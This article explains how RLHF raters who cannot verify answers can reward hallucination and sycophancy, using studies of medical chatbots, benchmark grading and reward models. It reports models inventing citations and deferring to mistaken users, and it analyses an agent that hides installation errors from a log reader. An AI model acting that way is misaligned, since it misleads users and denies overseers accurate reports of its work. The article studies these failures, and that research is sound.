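# Hallucination and sycophancy when human raters cannot check the answers

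## Hallucination, sycophancy and the people who rate model answers

Developers train most widely used large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, partly on human judgements. People mark the answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. Two familiar faults are hallucination, in which a model states something false or baseless as fact, and sycophancy, in which it goes along with a user who is mistaken. Raters who know the subject can often catch both, but others may prefer a faulty answer to a correct one, and training on that preference could make the fault more common. It is still unclear how much of today's hallucination and sycophancy arises this way.

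Pharmacists at Long Island University gave the free version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, questions that their drug information service had received in 2022 and 2023. One was whether Paxlovid, the COVID-19 antiviral, interacts with verapamil, a blood-pressure drug. ChatGPT indicated that there were no reported interactions, but the combination can lower blood pressure too far, as the study's lead author explained in PR Newswire's *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023). Pharmacists know the reason well. Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which inhibits an enzyme called CYP3A4 and so interacts with hundreds of drugs, as Science-Based Medicine points out.

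The graders in that study were pharmacists, so they caught the mistake, but a patient would have seen a clear and reassuring sentence. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examines how lay readers judge medical answers. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients, generated an answer to each with a language model, and had four physicians grade the results. The physicians' grades put 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group. Across the study's experiments, 300 lay participants rated a selection of answers, and on average they found the low-accuracy ones about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies. However, three grades of "maybe" out of four were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so part of the result concerns doubtful advice rather than wrong advice.

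### What the two words cover

Hallucination here means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user's claim that should be corrected.

Error is a broader category than hallucination or sycophancy. The Long Island pharmacists found 29 of ChatGPT's 39 answers unsatisfactory, but they classed only 10 as inaccurate. Twelve were incomplete and 11 did not directly address the question (some answers fell under more than one heading). An answer that leaves out a warning is bad, but it may contain no false statements. A wrong figure is not a hallucination if the model offers it as a guess. The word "unsupported" also covers some true statements, such as a dosage that has no basis but happens to be right. The clearest hallucinations in the study were among the references. The pharmacists asked for sources every time and got them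 in eight answers, all of which included publications that do not exist.

Sycophancy requires a user with a view, so researchers usually distinguish it from error by asking the same question with and without that view. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives the example of asking for the capital of France, then asking again and adding that you think it is London. If the model is wrong both times, it has made an error, but if it is wrong only the second time, sycophancy is the natural explanation.

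*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that some of this conformity reflects the model's own uncertainty, since a model with no firm answer is more easily swayed by a user's suggestion. The form of the suggestion also matters. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested three ways of presenting wrong suggestions. Two of them cut average performance by 11% and 7% relative to the models' normal level. The third attached a wrong solution that another model had produced, and performance fell by 34%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, both among the stronger models, were highly vulnerable to it. Some of that drop is probably deference, but some may be a failure to find the mistake in a plausible argument, which is closer to ordinary error.

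Hallucination and sycophancy often occur together. Suppose a patient writes that Paxlovid is surely fine with verapamil, and the model agrees and cites a trial that never took place. The model has then invented evidence for the patient's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar real exchange. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied only that this didn't seem right, the model apologised and named India instead, citing data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

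Hallucination and sycophancy can also occur separately. The original Paxlovid answer was a hallucination but not sycophantic, because the question contained no opinion to agree with. Another patient might say that she takes her verapamil at the same hour every day and therefore expects no trouble from Paxlovid. A reply that praises her discipline and correctly notes that regular timing matters could be true in every sentence and still be sycophantic, because it doesn't correct her conclusion.

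Papers draw the line between hallucination and sycophancy in different places. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) classifies excessive praise as a type of hallucination, "sycophancy hallucination". *Epistemic Traps* (2026) defines hallucination as the high-confidence assertion of falsehoods and argues that it is formally the same problem as sycophancy. In both, it argues, the model pursues something easy to observe (fluency in hallucination, agreement in sycophancy) because its picture of the world doesn't separate that from the real goal. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) treats the two traits separately, with one list of instructions to please the user and another to "make up a plausible answer rather than admitting uncertainty". *Epistemic Traps* may well be right that the two share a cause. They are still worth measuring separately, because changing the user's stated opinion can expose sycophancy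 but not a fabrication that the model produces regardless of that opinion.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for training a model on people's judgements. It usually starts with a model that the developer has already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. The base policy is the distribution of answers that this model gives before any training on a reward. The procedure then runs as follows.

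1. The model generates two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater reads them and marks the one they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would tend to prefer.
4. The developer trains the first model to produce answers that get high numbers from the reward model.

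The common way to turn choices into numbers in the third step is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the smooth, false answer "no reported interactions" has a reward of 2 and a correct but fussier answer has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose the false answer about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation. If 73 raters in 100 choose the false answer, the model ends up scoring it about one point higher. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards and has no term for truth, so a reward model that learns its raters' preferences perfectly also reproduces their blind spots.

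Reward models do not learn preferences perfectly, however. Sharma and colleagues cite a 52-billion-parameter reward model from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that predicted about 72% of raters' choices on comparisons it had not seen. Their own much simpler statistical model, which has the same logistic form as the formula above, predicted 71.3% from 23 labelled features of the answers. Both models therefore disagreed with the raters on more than a quarter of choices.

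In the fourth step the developer also decides how strongly to push the model toward high-reward answers, which is called the optimisation pressure. The model stays close to the base policy under light pressure, but any quirk in the reward is more likely to affect its answers as the pressure increases.

### Correctness, approval and predicted reward

Whether an answer is correct, whether the rater approves of it, and what the reward model predicts are three separate questions. People often treat them as one because a good answer should do well on all three. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol, and its programming task shows how the three can differ in practice.

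In that task a program counts as correct if it passes all of its problem's unit tests, which are small automatic checks that run the program on a chosen input and compare the output with the right one. Each problem had 34 tests on average. A student programmer had ten minutes to decide whether to approve a program. Wen and colleagues had too few of these human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a stand-in that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They based this on a pilot study in which students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The stand-in imitated the students fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, while the students' correlation with one another was only 0.63. True correctness had a lower correlation with the verdicts, at 0.49. The students' approval was therefore more closely related to passing the easy tests than to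 being correct, even though they had relevant training and could run the code themselves.

Two rates measure how well a rater identifies wrong answers. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater recognises as wrong. The false approval rate is the share that the rater accepts as right. Many papers, including Wen and colleagues', call this the false positive rate. A rater who accepts 20 of 50 wrong answers has a false approval rate of 40% and a detection rate of 60%.

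The two rates add up to 100% only when every answer is either approved or rejected, so it matters how a study treats unsure raters. Wen and colleagues asked for a confidence level in steps of 25 points and counted anything above 50% as approval, so a rater at exactly 50% counted as rejecting the answer. Studies with rating scales, like the one by Shekar and colleagues, do not give either rate directly.

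A rater's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these numbers. If a model is right 95% of the time, a rater who approves everything is also right 95% of the time, with a detection rate of zero. (A rater who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate and is no use either, so one needs to know how the rater treats correct answers as well.)

### Who rates answers in 2025 and 2026

Early accounts of RLHF featured crowdworkers, people who do short tasks for pay on online platforms, and such workers are still involved. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes workers on data work platforms who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its section on these workers covers fair pay and working conditions but not their qualifications. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model confirms that the training data include preference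 data for reinforcement learning.

Users also judge answers when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added this feedback to GPT-4o's training as an extra reward signal, then withdrew the update after the model became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the changes had weakened a primary reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". This is one company's explanation of its own mistake, and OpenAI blamed several changes in combination. Still, it suggests that sources of judgement differ a good deal in what they reward, and that the way they are combined affects the model's behaviour.

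Specialists have a growing part, but there is little public information about what they do. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in September under the EU's AI Act, mentions work with "experienced professionals" to create data on real-world knowledge work. The summary does not list who compares answers, which is a different job from creating examples. OpenAI's safety overview for the same model attributes part of the model's improvement to OpenAI's "grading during reinforcement learning", which could be done by people, programs or other models.

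Other models certainly do some of this rating across the industry. Sharma and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers had begun to use preference judgements from AI. A language model used this way is called an AI judge. Where a program can check the result, as with unit tests for code or a known final answer in mathematics, the developer can reward the model for passing the check and skip both the rater and the reward model.

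Together, these changes make a serious argument that raters' inability to check answers was a problem in 2023 but no longer is. Code and mathematics have automatic checks. Professionals can judge work in their own fields, and Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) claim in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that AI judges can learn their standards. They had experts on news reporting write explicit criteria, then tuned a judge to apply them. The judge reached an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus on whether an answer was neutral (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). These researchers work for or with Forum AI, which builds such judges, so an outside replication would be useful.

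Models also make fewer mistakes for raters to miss. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini averaged 92.7% and 97.6% accuracy on patients' questions about 20 cancer drugs. Those scores are much higher than 10 satisfactory answers out of 39, though the questions and scoring were different. Accuracy was lower on harder material, with four chatbots in *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* answering 83% to 86% of hospital pharmacy exam questions correctly.

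The argument is strong for questions with checkable results and for fields where a developer pays specialists to compare answers, but weaker elsewhere. Reducing the number of wrong answers does not help raters detect those that remain, and fewer errors overall need not mean fewer hallucinations. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 "hallucinates factual claims slightly more than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall", and that it stated answers confidently in a surprising number of cases where it was unsure. A model can become more accurate and still hallucinate more if, for instance, it abstains (says that it does not know) less often, and so gives more right answers and more false ones.

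Some questions have no answer that a specialist could look up. The Long Island pharmacists began with 45 questions and dropped six because the literature was too sparse for a data-driven response, though patients presumably wanted answers to those six as well. Much everyday advice about health, law or money is also hard to check because the right reply depends on details of the person's situation, and no unit test exists for it. Long answers are difficult too, since a specialist may know the field and still lack the time to look up every reference. The thumbs-up votes come from users rather than specialists, and many users asked the question because they did not know the answer.

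## How people judge answers they cannot check

A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is right usually has to give a verdict anyway. A patient who reads that Paxlovid has no reported interactions with verapamil cannot judge the pharmacology, but she can see whether the answer sounds confident, how long it is, how well it reads and whether it cites a source, and she can compare it with what she already thinks. People judge human advisers by the same signs, often sensibly, but a wrong answer can have all of them.

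### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone. One instruction was to write an authoritative and persuasive answer, another to write a cautious and uncertain one. Paid online workers marked the answers that contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The results below exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

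| Tone of the answer | Workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained the most errors, but workers reported the fewest errors in them. Even if every report was correct, the workers caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers (2.2 divided by 24.6), compared with 21% in answers produced with no instruction and 57% in cautious ones. The cautious answers were also shorter, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors.

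The researchers served as their own experts and concede that they were not an unbiased panel, but only a very large bias could produce a gap between 2% and 25%. Varying the complexity of the language made no significant difference to the workers' reports of factual errors. A separate group of workers rated the answers' overall quality, and these ratings had a 0.68 correlation with assertiveness. This result is harder to interpret, because a good answer may simply seem more assertive.

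*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence more cleanly. In the study, 301 participants each saw 40 questions, either academic multiple-choice or trivia, with a model's answer to each, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In one experiment, different participants saw the same answer introduced with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and their estimates rose with each step up in confidence.

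This is a good way to read those words if the model uses them accurately. The models' ordinary explanations did little to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this with AUC, the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Participants who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and the explanations mostly left it out.

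### Length

The same study varied the length of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People believed the longer versions more, though they may have been responding to the additional reasons rather than the word count. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57).

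People also tend to prefer longer replies when they ask their own questions. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where a user puts a question to two anonymous models with web search and picks the better reply. They then added features of the replies, including length, to the Bradley-Terry formula. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, so a reply that is one unit longer on their normalised scale has a predicted chance of winning of about 58%, up from 50%. On simple factual look-ups the coefficient was only 0.156, or about 54%. The preference for length therefore seems to depend on the question, and to be weaker when a short fact is enough.

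Length is a poor guide for choosing between two serious answers, which is the choice that raters of modern models mostly face. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) assembled 7,323 comparisons between paragraph-long answers and had annotators judge each pair against a reference answer that experts had reviewed. A rule based only on length matched the annotators 42.8% of the time in English and 52.6% in Chinese, while three people with doctorates, using the same references, averaged 83.3% and 76.5%. The test puts length at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately chose answers of similar quality and allowed ties, which a word count almost never produces. Length might still separate a serious answer from a lazy one.

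### Fluency and lay trust in medical answers

Fluency has become difficult to study because model answers are almost always fluent. Hosking and colleagues found grammar or spelling errors in only about 1% of answers and dropped the category from their later experiments. Fluency therefore rarely helps a rater choose between two model answers, but it may give models an advantage over people.

The medical study by Shekar and colleagues provides suggestive evidence about how people judge answers they cannot check. In one experiment, 96 lay participants imagined they were the patient and read a mixture of doctors' replies and answers by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which was which.

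| Source of the answer | Easy to understand (1 to 5) | Trustworthy (1 to 5) | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, high accuracy | 4.58 | 4.26 | 95% |
| Model, low accuracy | 4.48 | 4.06 | 87% |
| Doctor | 3.97 | 3.85 | 81% |

Participants answered yes or no when asked whether the advice was valid, so the 87% is close to a false approval rate, although some of the advice was doubtful rather than wrong. Of the three measures, only ease of understanding differed significantly between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' replies. Participants said they were about equally likely to follow the advice whichever kind of answer they had read.

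The study cannot settle whether people trusted the model because it wrote more clearly. The researchers compared the texts for word count, emotional tone and reading ease and found no significant differences. But a reading-ease formula does not measure typing errors, and one of the doctors' replies reprinted in the paper warns that tape can roll up until "you can gt a tight ring". Participants who took careful spelling as a sign of good medical advice would have rated that reply lower.

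### Expectations and first impressions

Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer can also affect how they judge it. Shekar and colleagues told some participants that all the answers came from a doctor and others that they came from an AI. The doctor label increased trust in the model's accurate answers but had no significant effect on trust in its inaccurate ones. Three physicians who knew which answers came from a model rated those answers significantly lower for accuracy and completeness, whereas six who did not know the source rated the two kinds about the same. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups of physicians.

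People's judgment of one quality of an answer can affect their judgment of another. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers answers that a model had written for a different request. The workers rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them. The mismatch did not make the answers less accurate, and the instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request.

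Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with their own opinions, and this preference causes much sycophancy. Looking things up only partly helps, since people may search for evidence that confirms their view.

### Citations

A citation differs from the other signs because it tells the reader where to check. Miroyan and colleagues found that users preferred replies with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209 (about a 55% chance of winning for a one-unit advantage). To test whether the sources' content mattered, they fetched the pages cited in roughly 800 conversations and had a language model judge whether each page supported the claim attached to it.

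Irrelevant citations, which linked to pages that did not back up the claim, were associated with nearly as much user approval (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Many of the irrelevant citations looked plausible at a glance. For example, the page covered a neighbouring topic, or the claim went slightly beyond its source. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in either direction, so users did not reliably penalise them.

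These votes are observational, and users may have been rewarding thoroughness, since thorough replies tend to contain more claims and more links. The language model that sorted the citations will also have made some mistakes, which would obscure the difference between the groups. Replies that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, apparently because its articles are broad and often out of date for questions about the news, so users did not prefer just any link to none. Still, if many users had been opening the links, the gap would probably be much wider than 0.29 versus 0.27.

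### When the signs are worth trusting

Raters may be less foolish than all this suggests. A colleague who knows a subject can usually discuss it in detail, say where she read something and admit where her knowledge runs out, while someone who is bluffing often cannot. Some evidence supports this view. In Hosking and colleagues' checks, answers in complex language had fewer factual errors than answers in simple language (18.6% against 25%). When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

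Raters who cannot check an answer can reasonably judge it by signs such as confidence and detail, as long as right answers show those signs more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. At first, 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones are confident and detailed, and a rater approves exactly those. The developer then trains the model on the rater's approval, and the model learns to write almost everything in a confident and detailed way without learning any new facts.

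| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that show the sign | 56 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Wrong answers that show the sign | 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Answers that the rater approves | 62 | 97 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 90% | 72% |
| False approval rate | 20% | 90% |

Before training, the rater does better by going by the sign than by approving everything, with 80 correct verdicts out of 100 (56 approvals and 24 rejections) instead of 70. After training, going by the sign gives 73, hardly better than approving everything. The developer sees approval rise from 62% to 97% and could easily mistake this for a large improvement in the model.

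Bayes' rule shows what has gone wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{sign})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sign})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction measures how strong the sign is as evidence. It starts at 0.8/0.2, or 4, and falls to 1/0.9, or about 1.1. At exactly 1, the sign would provide no evidence. The same arithmetic applies to a rater's verdict. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers judged 95% of the accurate model answers valid and 87% of the inaccurate ones, so a verdict of "valid" multiplied the odds of accuracy by only about 1.09. Rejections were more informative because they were 2.6 times as common for inaccurate answers (13%) as for accurate ones (5%), but readers rejected few answers.

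Raters would soon stop relying on confidence and detail if they later learned which answers were wrong. But raters who cannot check the answers usually never find out, so they have no reason to change a habit that used to work well for them.

The numbers in the table are invented, so they don't show how far real training moves a model in this direction. Hosking and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence. They found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But Cohere had also trained its model on preference scores, by a different method, and the two models differ in many other ways. The researchers call the result preliminary, which seems right.

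### Missing knowledge, missing time and missing motivation

Three raters might approve the false answer about Paxlovid for different reasons. The first has never heard of drug interactions and would not know where to look. The second could find the right answer in a database but has only 90 seconds. The third is a pharmacist who knows that ritonavir causes drug interactions, but she skims the answer because nobody asked her to check it. All three give the reward model the same vote. A developer who wants better votes needs to know which kind of rater it has, because what helps one may not help another.

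Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments largely isolate the effect of missing knowledge. After judging the model's answer, participants gave their own, and 82% of the time they chose the same one as the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better wording of the model's confidence helped people see which answers were doubtful, but it did not help them find the right ones.

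Asking people how much they know does not identify the better judges. Participants who rated their expertise on a topic above 50% were not clearly better at spotting the model's errors on that topic. Discarding the verdicts that raters feel unsure about would not solve the problem either. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that people judging factual claims with the help of search results or a model's explanations had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong.

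Giving raters the knowledge they lack does help. The annotators for *LFQA-E* had some background in the subject and a reviewed reference answer, so they had to compare texts rather than remember facts. Two annotators independently judged each pair of answers, and their agreement was about 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But somebody must first produce a trustworthy reference, which is impossible for unsettled questions.

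Even with the reference, Fan and colleagues' annotators took around seven minutes over each comparison. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, and their workers earned a median of more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes a pair. In that time a worker had to look for seven kinds of error in two answers, with instructions to use Google or Wikipedia for the facts. Seven minutes at the same hourly rate would cost about £1.50 a pair, so a developer that pays by the item is in effect choosing how much checking it gets when it sets the rate.

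More time is not enough on its own, however. Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people took and their accuracy (0.099). Among people who had only a model's explanation to go on, the correlation was -0.54, so longer times went with less accurate judgements. Hard claims may simply take longer, and the study did not assign time at random. Another plausible explanation is that extra time helps people who have an independent source to consult but does little for those rereading a persuasive mistake.

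Missing motivation is the easiest cause to overlook, because hiring experts seems to solve the problem. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, tested ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Few raters will ever know their material better, because each of the ten wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. Each then spent a two-hour session reading a model's answers for the first time and voicing their reactions.

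All ten experts noticed places where the model had misread their papers. Only one noticed fabricated details in a citation, and only because the model had got that expert's own name wrong. The researchers then gave the experts a checklist of specific kinds of error, including made-up citations. This time eight experts found made-up citations, according to the study's table, though only five are named in the text. The checklist always came second, so a second reading may account for some of the difference. Even so, most of these experts could recognise a false citation in their own field but did not do so until someone asked them to look.

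"Motivation" may be a harsh word for this, since the experts were volunteers who were plainly engaged with the task. They put their effort into the science and lacked a reason to look at the references. A list of questions gave them one, which more pay or another hour might not have done.

Checklists have a similar, milder effect on ordinary raters. When Hosking and colleagues had workers go through the types of error before giving an overall score, their scores reflected the errors more closely than those of workers who gave only a score. But the workers who used the checklist also missed most of the factual mistakes, so a checklist cannot replace knowledge or time. Passing a general attention test does not guarantee that a rater checks facts, either. The study's workers scored the answer to the wrong request below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time, which shows that they were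 reading, but raters can notice that an answer is off topic without looking up any facts.

That study does not show whether its workers lacked time or motivation, since they were free to search but had a financial reason to move on. A developer could test this by paying one group by the hour and requiring another to attach a source to every verdict, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

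## Why confident fabrication earns approval

A model that does not know an answer can guess or abstain. Raters influence which it learns to do, because training makes the answers they approve more common. A rater who rarely notices mistakes may therefore unintentionally teach a model to make things up.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model's guess has probability $p$ of being right. A rater approves every right answer and catches wrong ones at detection rate $d$. She rejects the guess only when it is wrong and she notices, which happens with probability $(1-p)d$, so the chance of approval is

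$$P(\text{guess approved}) = 1 - (1-p)d$$

If raters approve a share $a$ of abstentions, guessing earns more approval than abstaining whenever

$$d < \frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

Suppose the model's guesses on some questions are right 30% of the time, and raters approve half of all abstentions.

| Detection rate | Guesses approved | Abstentions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 50% |
| 0.71 | 50% | 50% |
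| 0.5 | 65% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 50% |

Raters reward the model for guessing when they catch fewer than about 71% of its wrong answers, and for abstaining when they catch more.

When $d$ is below $1-a$, a guess earns more approval than an abstention, even if the guess is certain to be wrong. In this example, that applies to any rater who misses more than half of the wrong answers. At a detection rate of 0.2, an invented drug trial still earns approval 80% of the time. Shekar and colleagues' lay readers rejected 13% of low-accuracy answers. If that is a rough guide to patients' detection rate, patients would have to approve 87% of abstentions for abstaining to earn as much approval as fabricating.

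The 50% figure for abstentions is an assumption, but it has a natural meaning when raters compare two answers, as they usually do in RLHF. Suppose a rater compares a guess with "I don't know" and picks the guess unless she sees that it is wrong. The guess then wins with probability $1-(1-p)d$, and under the Bradley-Terry formula it gets the higher reward if it wins more than half the time.

The calculation also assumes that raters approve every right answer and that the detection rate is fixed. Real raters reject some right answers, which slightly lowers the expected approval from guessing. Confident wording can lower the detection rate, which makes approval of a guess more likely. The model can learn to guess without estimating $p$ or $d$, because training reinforces whatever raters approved.

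### Grading that gives no credit for abstaining

Better detection is not enough if abstentions earn nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks work this way, typically giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the notation above, $d$ is 1 and $a$ is 0, so a guess earns $p$ on average. Guessing is therefore worthwhile whenever it has any chance of being right, as on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

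In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese developer, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but under this kind of grading, guessing still scores better on average than not answering.

The researchers checked ten benchmarks used by popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has AI judges score replies to real users' requests out of 10. On its scale, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing a hallucination.

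In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on most questions. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower score had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

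Kalai and colleagues also argue that this kind of grading perpetuates hallucination, because benchmark scores affect how developers choose data, methods and models. This is plausible, but it is the least tested part of their case, since they did not train a model under two grading rules and compare the results. The pressure from leaderboards is probably real, but developers can evidently resist it. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though its caution lowered its accuracy.

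### Penalties for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. Choose a confidence level $t$ above which the model ought to answer, then give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, and the model does better to abstain.

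Error penalties are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess freely when the penalty is small and hold back when it is large. Without that information, no single level of caution suits every user.

They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025. They also tried a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The method looked harmful when measured by ordinary accuracy. For example, GPT-5's score fell from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helped the other three models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected it.

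However, stating the penalty did not make the models abstain often enough. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points their scores without the double-checking method were negative, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

The remedy also depends on someone catching the wrong answers. SimpleQA has an answer key, so nearly every mistake costs points. If raters do the marking and an uncaught error counts as right, the expected score becomes

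$$1 - \frac{(1-p)d}{1-t}$$

With $t = 0.75$, $p = 0.3$ and a perfect detection rate, guessing scores −1.8, so the penalty discourages it. At a detection rate of 0.2, the same guess scores 0.44. The rule was meant to stop the model from answering unless it was 75% sure, but at this lower detection rate it rewards answering at any level of confidence, including zero.

A developer could try to compensate with a larger penalty. At a detection rate of 0.2, a penalty of 19 points would bring the threshold back to 75%. But the model would also incur that penalty whenever a rater wrongly rejected a right answer. If raters rejected 5% of right answers, as Shekar and colleagues' lay readers did, an answer that was certainly right would earn 0.95 points from approvals and lose 0.95 points from wrongful rejections, so the model would gain nothing on average by giving it. The developer would also need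 to know the detection rate, which varies between subjects and is hardest to measure where it is low.

Using an AI judge does not automatically solve this problem. Kalai and colleagues note that AI judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

A rater who understands a subject can still miss an error if she didn't see all of the work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees some evidence of what an AI system did, forms beliefs about the rest, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to do the work that looks best to her, which may not be the best work.

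Their main example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the rater is too ready to take a log without errors as a sign of success, training favours hiding a failed installation over leaving the error visible.

The theory uses two kinds of error. Overestimation is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the work's true value, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues define two bad outcomes relative to some other way of behaving:

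- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the work more on average, and the work looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the work less on average, but the work is actually worse.

Their theorem compares a system that looks best to the rater but isn't with one that is best but doesn't look it. If the same events always produce the same evidence, the first system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It looks better than the second system but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so it can be larger only if average overestimation is higher or average underestimation is lower.

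This framework applies to invented citations. Suppose a real supporting reference adds 2 units of value to an answer, and an invented one subtracts 4 because it may mislead the reader. The rater does not open references but believes that 90% of them are real, so she values any reference at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4.

| Answer | True value of the reference | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 0 |
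| Real reference | 2 | 1.4 |
| Invented reference | −4 | 1.4 |

A model that cannot recall a real source should leave the reference out. Training instead rewards it for inventing one, which raises the rater's overestimation from 0 to 5.4, so this is deceptive inflation. The term applies whenever training favours behaviour that gives the rater false beliefs, even if the model intends nothing.

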